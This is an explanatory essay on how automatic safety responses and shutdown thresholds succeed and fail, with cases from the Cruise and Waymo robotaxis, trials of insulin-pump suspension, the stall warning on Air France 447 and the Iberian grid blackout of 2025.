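| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
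| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car's software inferred where the impact had occurred from the tracked object's position just before contact. By then its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

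Cruise's rules prescribed an emergency stop after a frontal collision with anything that might be a person. For a side collision they prescribed a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. In simplified form, the rules for these two types of impact were:

| Impact | Already in the outermost lane? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Front | yes or no | emergency stop |
| Side | yes | stay |
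| Side | no | pull over |

These rules pass the previous section's tests for completeness and consistency. The car looked up "side" and "no" when the correct entries were "front" and "yes", and then did what the table says. The second mistake came from the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not register that the car was already in a suitable place. Exponent named the wrong side-impact judgement as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

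The software also could not reliably identify what the car had hit, and it lost track of the pedestrian several times in the last two seconds. These errors did not affect the response to the collision, because Cruise used a cautious catch-all that treated every object other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a person. The software estimated the location of the impact as front, rear, left or right, and responded the same way whether that estimate was doubtful or certain. Adding Leveson's "unknown" value would have required the designers to write a response for doubtful estimates.

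The right response in that case depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $D$ the harm of dragging a person, and $B$ the harm of blocking the lane until help arrives. Pulling over is the better choice only if

$$pD < B$$

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay put unless the probability $p$ that moving would drag someone is below 1 in 10,000. That much confidence would be hard to justify with tracking data that drops out just before the impact.

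A much simpler check ended the dragging. One wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and when the accumulated difference grew large enough, the car classed itself as degraded and stopped. The check worked without any interpretation of the collision. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet without it.

### What Koopman would change

Koopman thinks the car had enough evidence to stay where it was. It had tracked the pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and a side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging. Yet it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. Under this rule, the car stays still by default, and the software has to establish that moving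 is safe.

Koopman also recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff, who can see through its cameras and advise it. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly. This is a guess about their motives, though Cruise's cars had blocked San Francisco streets in well-publicised incidents that summer.

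There is less agreement about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely only if it had requested braking by the moment she landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well. Koopman stresses that the computer had just enough time but braked half a second late. Koopman also objects to the car's earlier acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was in its lane. The car accelerated because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not plan for one.

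Cruise paid for the investigation and blacked out much of the technical analysis. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, criticises those redactions and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Smith also worries that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become shorthand for the event and leaves out the human driver who hit her first. The finding that the car misjudged the impact and so chose the wrong response is easier to believe because it was unfavourable to Cruise.

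California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

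This arrangement largely worked for most of the afternoon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, which left some cars stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area and said the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop, so the rule for dark signals worked most of the time.

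The city fared worse than those percentages suggest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At about 2:20 pm, well before the backlog that Waymo describes, firefighters had to move another on their way to the substation where the outage began. The agency says its records probably miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also admits that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage.

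### One car asking and hundreds asking

Asking a person is a sensible catch-all for a single car, but all the cars share the same people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty if the cars run into difficulties at different times.

In this invented example of how such a system fails, 20 assistants serve one city and each answer takes half a minute, so together they can give 40 answers a minute. During a blackout, each car drives for five minutes between requests. If the requests come at even intervals, the waits are as follows.

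| Cars in the blackout area | Wait for each answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 minutes | at most 1 |
| 200 | 0.5 minutes | 18 |
| 400 | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 800 | 15 minutes | 600 |

The jump between the second and third rows comes from the limit on answers. If $A$ is the number of answers a minute, $T$ the driving time between requests and $m$ the time an answer takes, the assistants can keep up with at most $A(T+m)$ cars, which is 220 here. Above that number, with $N$ cars in the area, the wait is

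$$W = \frac{N}{A} - T$$

If a system can give forty answers a minute, and each answer lets one car drive for five minutes, it can keep only 200 cars moving. Each additional car means one more standing still. A test with 200 cars or fewer would not reveal this problem.

The real backlog was much milder than the one in the last row, but it had two features that make such a queue worse. The requests had a common cause, as when many protective devices trip together, so they did not arise independently. A car returning to a depot also still has to cross dark signals, and may ask for help at each one. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides.

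Waymo's hotline for emergency services also depended on a limited number of people. According to SFMTA, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later hearing and blamed the surge in requests for the hotline's slow answers as well. Waymo also agreed that it relied too much on police and firefighters to move disabled cars.

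A completeness test on one car's rules cannot detect an overload across the fleet, because "ask and wait" is a defined response for every dark signal. Designers could have detected it by applying Jaffe and Leveson's criterion for overload to the whole fleet.

### Explanations and remedies

Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman's view that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. On this view, the fault lies with the people who decided how many cars to keep on the road with a given number of assistants. But the instruction to wait for an answer was part of the cars' software, so the two kinds of failure overlap. If the wait had a time limit, a car could have pulled over when it expired, or crossed by the four-way-stop rule without confirmation. Either would have shortened the queue, but crossing without confirmation would have removed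 the check in exactly the cases where the car had requested one.

Soon after the event, Smith considered three explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the power cut might have disabled wireless links, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo reported a backlog a few days later, but its account does not show whether there were too few assistants or they answered requests in a bad order.

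The order in which a remote assistant answers requests matters because some robotaxis were blocking others, as Smith noticed in the pictures. Suppose three cars are in a line and the front car's request arrives last. An assistant who works in order of arrival answers the two cars behind it first, but neither can move, so those answers are wasted and the cars may have to send new requests. Smith therefore argues that remote assistance should treat the cars as parts of one system.

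Smith also uses the blackout to argue that the definition of the minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. At level 4 of SAE's scale, a car must be able to reach that condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Under a minimum standard, a company could no longer count a stop in the middle of a junction as success.

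Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in the early days of the service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. According to its filing, it has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason the lights are off, so they send fewer requests.

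In the invented example, if each car drives for 20 minutes between requests instead of five, the same 20 assistants can keep up with 820 cars. Without that change, Waymo would need nearly four times as many assistants for the same number of cars. But each car then makes more decisions without asking a person, and the Cruise crash shows what can happen when a car decides wrongly. Letting cars decide for themselves is fairly safe at a dark signal in an area that a person has marked as blacked out, because the mark already provides much of the confirmation that a request would.

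Koopman's proposal to wait for a person after a collision would add few requests on an ordinary day, since collisions are rare and mostly unrelated, but an earthquake might cause many requests at once. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. An inquiry that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in March found that response times and operators' qualifications vary significantly between companies.

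### Later stoppages and the freeway bar

California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. The rules let local officials keep the cars out of certain areas during an emergency (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and had to wait for tow trucks. Even stopping was therefore not something these cars could sustain indefinitely. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures.

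SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis waiting behind a disabled Waymo car at a junction. Human drivers gradually realised that the line was not moving and overtook it. Waiting behind a stopped car is the right response in a traffic jam, but not when the car has broken down. The robotaxis may have misclassified the breakdown as a traffic jam, or identified it correctly and been waiting for help. Waymo has not published enough detail to tell which.

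On freeways, the main problem was recognition. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the cars' software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

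California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

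That may be harder to demonstrate than a remedy for the blackout. Engineers can calculate how many requests a given number of assistants can answer, and test the system with simulated requests. There is no similar calculation for construction zones, which differ in cones, signs, lighting and layout. Waymo's corrections after the incidents in May did not prevent the ones in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, which may be why three of them entered one closure.

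Waymo says none of the construction-zone incidents in November caused an injury or a collision. Its overall record is good. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports the company's own estimate that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road.

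These figures count crashes, so they leave out a blocked ambulance, or a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. They are also weak evidence about freeways, which probably account for a small share of the miles in the comparison. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025 and stopped for part of the following summer.

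## How is a shutdown threshold set, and how does it err?

The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because the mismatch between its wheel speeds reached a shutdown threshold, which took about four seconds. A lower threshold would have ended the dragging sooner, but it would probably also have stopped cars whose wheels were only slipping on ice or gravel.

Better sensors, repeated readings and voting among several sensors can all ease this conflict, though each has drawbacks. Some of the best evidence on how trips work in practice comes from randomised trials of insulin pumps.

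### The parts of a trip

The designer of a trip chooses what to measure, where to set the limit, how long a reading must stay beyond it, and how the system restarts. Take an electric car whose battery pack disconnects itself when it gets too hot. Suppose that the cells suffer serious damage at 60 °C, that the hottest normal drive brings them to 45 °C, and that the sensor can be wrong by 2 °C. Suppose also that the worst fault warms the pack by 6 °C a minute, and that confirming the reading and opening the contacts take half a minute. (These figures are illustrative.) The limit $L$ then has to satisfy

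$$N + e < L < H - e - rt$$

where $N$ is the highest normal temperature, $e$ the sensor error, $H$ the temperature at which harm begins, $r$ the fastest rise and $t$ the delay. Any limit between 47 and 55 °C will do.

If the worst fault warmed the pack by 30 °C a minute, the limit would have to be above 47 °C and below 43 °C, which is impossible. The designer would then need a shorter delay or a different measurement, such as electric current. In a short circuit, the current jumps at once, while the temperature takes time to rise.

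A latching trip stays tripped until someone resets it, even if the measurement returns to normal. The battery's trip should probably latch, because a disconnected pack cools down even if the fault remains, and reconnecting it could start the overheating again. A trip that resets itself suits a system that can't stay off for long. Without hysteresis or a minimum time off, such a trip may switch the system on and off rapidly.

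### False trips and missed trips

A false trip stops the system when there is no danger, and a missed trip leaves it running despite danger. Either error can injure someone who depends on an insulin pump. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the pump delivers it under the skin all day. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma and death, and a sleeping person may not notice it. Too little lets glucose rise and after some hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. To guard against hypoglycaemia, some pumps stop when a glucose sensor's reading falls to a limit, often 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

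The sensors that Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, used in a trial of such a pump had an average error of 13.6%, or nearly 10 mg/dL at a true value of 70. If the errors follow a bell curve of about that width, a single reading has these chances of causing a mistake:

| Limit | False trip when glucose is really 90 | Missed trip when glucose is really 54 |
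|---|---|---|
| 60 mg/dL | 0.6% | 31% |
| 70 mg/dL | 5% | 9% |
| 80 mg/dL | 20% | 1.5% |

Raising the limit reduces missed trips but increases false ones. Only a more accurate measurement reduces both. Halving the measurement error would bring the chance of each below 0.5% at a limit of 70. Without a better sensor, the designer has to decide how many false trips are worth accepting to avoid one missed trip. That depends on how often the danger occurs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

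### Repeated readings

Even very rare errors can cause many false shutdowns when a sensor takes many readings. At one reading a second, a sensor takes about 31.5 million readings a year. If one in a million falsely crosses the limit and a single crossing triggers a shutdown, the system has about 32 false shutdowns a year. If a shutdown requires two crossings in a row and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about one every 30,000 years.

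Sensor errors often persist, though. If each false crossing has a 90% chance of continuing into the next reading, requiring three consecutive readings past the threshold still leaves about 26 false trips a year.

Waiting for more readings also delays a necessary trip. Two extra seconds rarely matter for a battery, but many glucose sensors report only every five minutes, so two extra readings take ten minutes. Glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute drops another 20 mg/dL in that time. Requiring all three readings to be below the limit also makes missed trips more likely. If true glucose is 54 mg/dL and the limit is 70 mg/dL, each reading has a 91% chance of being below the limit, so three independent readings are all below it only about 75% of the time.

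### Voting among sensors

Taking readings from several sensors at the same time avoids most of the delay. Suppose that each sensor, together with its wiring, misses 1% of real dangers and falsely signals danger 1% of the time, and that the sensors err independently.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
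| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two sensors reduce one kind of error and double the other, while two-out-of-three voting reduces both. It misses a danger only if at least two sensors fail together. With $p$ as the chance that one fails, that probability is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

which is 0.03% when $p$ is 1%.

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but identical sensors can share a design flaw, a power supply, a careless technician or bad weather. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three. This adds 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, bringing the total to about 0.08%, most of it from the shared cause. A fourth identical sensor would nearly eliminate the independent part but leave the 0.05% unchanged. Reducing the shared failures requires sensors that work differently or have separate power supplies.

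The international standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for chemical plants and other process industries, use this reasoning. They grade rarely needed protective functions by their average probability of failing when needed. The third of their four grades requires a probability below 0.1%. The three sensors in the example would use less than a third of that allowance if their failures were independent, but about four fifths of it with the shared cause, leaving little for the computer and the valve.

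MCAS relied on a single sensor. Most insulin pumps do too, because few people want to wear three glucose sensors. A finger-prick blood test can serve as a second sensor of a different type, but only when someone is awake to do it.

### The 2013 trial of threshold suspension

An insulin pump that could stop itself went on sale outside the United States in 2009. When the wearer's glucose fell to the set limit, the pump sounded an alarm and stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours, then restarted unless the wearer had intervened earlier. Bergenstal's team tested it in the ASPIRE In-Home trial, funded by Medtronic, the pump's manufacturer.

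The trial enrolled 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week preliminary period. For three months, 121 used a pump with the trip, initially set at 70 mg/dL, and 126 used a pump and sensor without it. The first group had to keep the trip on from 10 pm to 8 am and could choose whether to use it during the day.

| At night | With the trip | Without it |
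|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose events per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of an event (depth below 65 mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Share of sensor readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The trip did not raise average glucose, judging by a blood test that covers several months. Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis. But the same sensor controlled the pump and measured the outcome, so the trial could not determine how many trips were false.

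Four people, all in the group without the trip, had severe hypoglycaemia, with seizures, a coma or a need for medical help. If the trip made no difference, all four cases would fall in that group by chance about one time in 15. In one case, the sensor reading never fell below 76 mg/dL, so a trip set at 70 would not have activated.

The results also show that this trip works slowly, because insulin already under the skin continues to act. The pump stopped for the full two hours at night in 1,438 cases. When these stops ended, a third of sensor readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours after the restart, only 4% were that low, but 26% were above 200 mg/dL. Some people may have eaten sugar in the meantime, which the trial did not record. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement by Italian specialists, warns against relying on suspension to treat low glucose,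 because it acts too slowly. It also warns that eating sugar while the pump is off treats the same low twice and makes a rebound more likely.

### From a trip to a regulator

A pump that acts this slowly has to act early, so predictive pumps estimate where glucose will be in half an hour. One of them, Basal-IQ, stops if it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes, and restarts when the trend reverses, according to the case report *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*. If glucose is at 130 and falling by 2 a minute, a straight-line forecast gives 70, so the pump stops at once. A pump with a fixed limit of 70 would wait another half hour. But if glucose would have levelled off at 100 anyway, the early stop was a false trip. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* reports that the MiniMed 640G reduces this risk by also requiring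 the current reading to be less than 70 mg/dL above the wearer's chosen limit.

*Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* compared people's lowest glucose with prediction on and off in three situations. When the pump had been set to deliver too much insulin overnight, prediction raised the lowest glucose from about 49 to 70 mg/dL, though only six people took part. After an extra dose of insulin, prediction raised it from 60 to 67. After exercise, the increase was only from 61 to 63, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because stopping the pump removes the cause of low glucose only when the pump's steady flow is the problem.

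The benefit can be hard to detect in people who rarely have very low glucose. In the QUEST trial, reported in *Intermittent Scanning Glucose Monitoring or Predicted Low Suspend Pump Treatment*, children spent 1.4% of the time below 54 mg/dL with a predictive pump and 2.3% with an ordinary pump and a separate sensor. The difference was not statistically significant, and in 19 of the 51 observations the child had no readings that low.

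Newer pumps also increase insulin when glucose is high, so they are regulators with a set point. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a randomised trial published in December 2025, used a set point of 120 mg/dL and recommended alerts at 70 and 300. The pump is meant to control glucose day to day, and the alerts prompt a person to step in if it fails.

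In *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes*, Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) pooled 46 randomised trials covering 4,113 participants. Compared with an ordinary pump, the more advanced automated systems increased the time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL by 24 percentage points, or nearly six hours a day, mainly by reducing time with high glucose. The effect on time below 70 mg/dL, which the original shutdown was designed to reduce, remained very uncertain. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues also found signs that trials with unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

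The earlier *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* is more encouraging about low glucose, counting 377 episodes in adults while they used automated delivery, against 662 in comparison periods. There is less evidence to help patients choose between brands. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) note in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* that no randomised trial has compared the commercial systems directly.

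### False low readings

Lying on a glucose sensor can cause a false trip. The pressure reduces blood flow around the sensor and makes glucose appear to fall, as *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* explains. Repeated readings don't help much, because the error lasts as long as the person lies on it.

Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, followed a 10-year-old boy with an automated insulin pump for two weeks. Pressure on the sensor produced falsely low readings, the pump reduced or stopped his insulin, and his glucose often rose too high afterwards. His carers gave 18 manual corrections and had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights. Despite these episodes, his glucose was steadier overall. This single case was chosen because the problem occurred, so it doesn't show how common the cycle is.

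Faulty sensors can cause the same error on a larger scale. In November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. MedTech Dive reports that the warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States and that Abbott traced the fault to one production line. Wearing two sensors from that line would therefore have given little protection. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. The FDA warns that false low readings could lead people to skip insulin doses or eat unnecessary carbohydrates. Its count does not separate harms that followed people's own decisions from those that followed automatic insulin suspensions.

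Basal-IQ can suspend insulin for at most two hours in any two and a half. This cap limits the harm from one false low reading, but protects less against a sensor stuck at a low reading. A stuck sensor could still cause the system to withhold up to four fifths of the steady insulin flow.

Sensors can also read too high. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) describes an earlier recall for this fault, with two injuries reported. If a pump's only automatic response is to stop insulin, a falsely high reading makes it fail to stop when it should. An automated pump may also deliver more insulin in response, so the same fault can do more harm.

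Bergenstal's team excluded events from their main analysis if the reading had just changed by more than 5 mg/dL a minute, which is faster than glucose normally changes in the body. A pump could apply the same test before it trips and reject readings that fail. Such a validity rule prevents some false trips, but it causes a missed trip whenever it rejects a true reading.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

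A rule for deciding which sensor readings were valid silenced the stall warning on an Air France Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators BEA, explains that the warning used the highest valid reading from three angle-of-attack sensors. One high reading was enough to trigger it, which favours false warnings over missed ones.

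But the angle sensors need enough airflow to read reliably. If all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots (111 km/h), the software treated all three angles as invalid, so the warning could not sound. The rule was meant to prevent false warnings.

The aircraft measured its airspeed with three pitot probes, tubes that face into the wind. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked them. Voting among the three probes could not correct a fault they shared. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, leaving only the stall warning. The pilot at the controls raised the nose.

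| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:51 | The warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| about 2:11:45 | The measured speeds become invalid and the warning stops, with the wing at more than 40° to the air |
| about 2:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose, the speeds become valid, and the warning returns |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

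By the time the warning stopped, the three displayed speeds had already recovered from the icing and agreed with one another. The stall itself made them invalid again. From then on, lowering the nose brought the warning back, and raising it made the warning stop. At least twice, the pilot responded to the returning warning by raising the nose.

The software treated "no valid angle" the same as "no stall". A latching warning would have avoided this by continuing, once it had sounded in flight, until a valid reading showed a safe angle. At 35,000 feet, a measured speed below 60 knots means something is seriously wrong with either the aircraft or its sensors, so silence is a poor response. BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works when measured speeds are very low.

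A better rule might not have saved the flight. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the moment the warning first stopped, and BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by then. BEA also blamed the crew's control inputs, their lack of training for this situation and a cockpit display that did not identify the speed problem.

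In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court found them "solely and entirely responsible". AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, and that the crash led to new rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training.

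### Why people ignore or switch off protection

The BEA found that in similar events other crews had also failed to react to stall warnings as expected, and had tended to treat the warnings as spurious. They had some reason to, because at cruising speed the wing's normal angle to the airflow is only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the warning. Once the automatic protection is off, moderate turbulence can briefly trigger the warning when there is no real danger.

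When danger is rare, even a fairly accurate trip is often wrong. Suppose a pump wearer's glucose is at a harmless 90 mg/dL in 95 readings out of 100 and at a dangerous 54 in the other five. With the error rates from the earlier table, half of the crossings are false at a limit of 70, and 80% are false at a limit of 80.

ASPIRE In-Home measured how often people cut automatic pump shutdowns short or had the feature switched off. The pumps stopped about twice per person per day, and 56% of the stops lasted less than five minutes. A stop would otherwise have lasted two hours, so the wearers must have restarted the pump in most cases. During the day, close to two thirds of stops were that short. The shutdown feature was switched on 85.5% of the time. If everyone followed the instruction to use it at night, it was off for about a quarter of the daytime. The wearers' reasons were not reported. Some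 may have eaten sugar and no longer needed the stop, and others may have been tired of interruptions.

Switching the trip off can affect safety more than the choice of limit does. In the earlier table, a limit of 80 misses 1.5% of readings at a dangerous 54, compared with 9% for a limit of 70. But if the extra false trips lead a wearer to switch the trip off a quarter of the time, the limit of 80 misses about 26%.

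The boy's carers in Altnickel's report also became less responsive to repeated alerts. They could not safely ignore the alerts, because some of his low readings may have been real, and the lowest was 39 mg/dL.

Trusting a trip can also change how people behave. *Glycemic variability through the perspective of the glycemia risk index* found that young people with predictive pumps had fewer low-glucose readings in the first month, but the readings had increased again by the third. The study attributes the increase to wearers relying on the pump and no longer eating sugar early to prevent a low. This explanation was not tested, but if it is right, part of the protection in the first month came from the wearers' own caution.

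Designers can reduce the temptation to switch protection off by giving people a quick way to check an alarm, such as a blood test or a second type of sensor. They can also make overrides expire, so the protection comes back on by itself. Frequent trips may mean the regulator needs adjusting. The Italian position statement recommends changing a pump's insulin settings if the pump always suspends at the same time of day or night.

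## What happens when many protective devices trip together?

An insulin pump that stops by mistake affects one person. Many other automatic shutdowns protect parts of a shared system, such as power stations on a grid or servers behind a website. When one part disconnects, the rest have to take over its work, which can push them past their own limits.

### Ten generators and one load

Ten generators share a load of 100 equally, and each trips if it carries more than 12. Normally each carries 10. If one fails, the other nine carry 11.1 each and keep running. If two fail, the other eight carry 12.5 each, so all eight trip and customers lose all power.

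| Generators lost | Load on each of the others | Load to cut to bring each back to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 28 |

With $n$ generators, a total load $F$ and a limit $c$, the group survives the loss of $k$ generators only if

$$\frac{F}{n-k} \le c$$

Spare capacity helps, since with a limit of 15 the group survives three losses, though not four. But growing demand uses up the spare capacity without visible signs. If the load rises to 110, each generator carries 11, still below the original limit of 12. With that limit, a single failure now puts 12.2 on each of the others, and they all trip.

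Varied limits make a collapse more likely here, even though the generators don't all trip at once. If half the generators trip above 11 and half above 13, the average limit is still 12, but one failure raises the load on each of the others to 11.1. The generators with the lower limit then trip, leaving four or five to carry at least 20 each, and those trip too.

Planned load shedding, in which the operator disconnects some customers, works much better. After two failures the remaining eight generators can carry 96, so cutting the load by 4 keeps the power on for everyone else. The cut has to come before the eight trip, so their protective devices need to wait briefly before tripping, and the equipment has to tolerate a small overload for that long. Each further generator lost adds 12 to the necessary cut.

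Grid operators generally follow the N-1 rule, which means planning for the grid to survive any single failure. A second problem soon afterwards can still overload the grid. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt (kV) line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, and the overloads grew.

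### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, rising voltage rather than extra load pushed one power plant after another past its limit. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate.

The cause lies in reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, while a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power and raises it. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, regardless of the voltage.

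In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid had twice begun to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff switched them by hand and had disconnected some when the swings pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 pm, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

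| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
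| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. The second group of plants disconnected 19 seconds after the first, and the third a second later. More than 50 million people lost power, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report.

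### Which devices tripped early?

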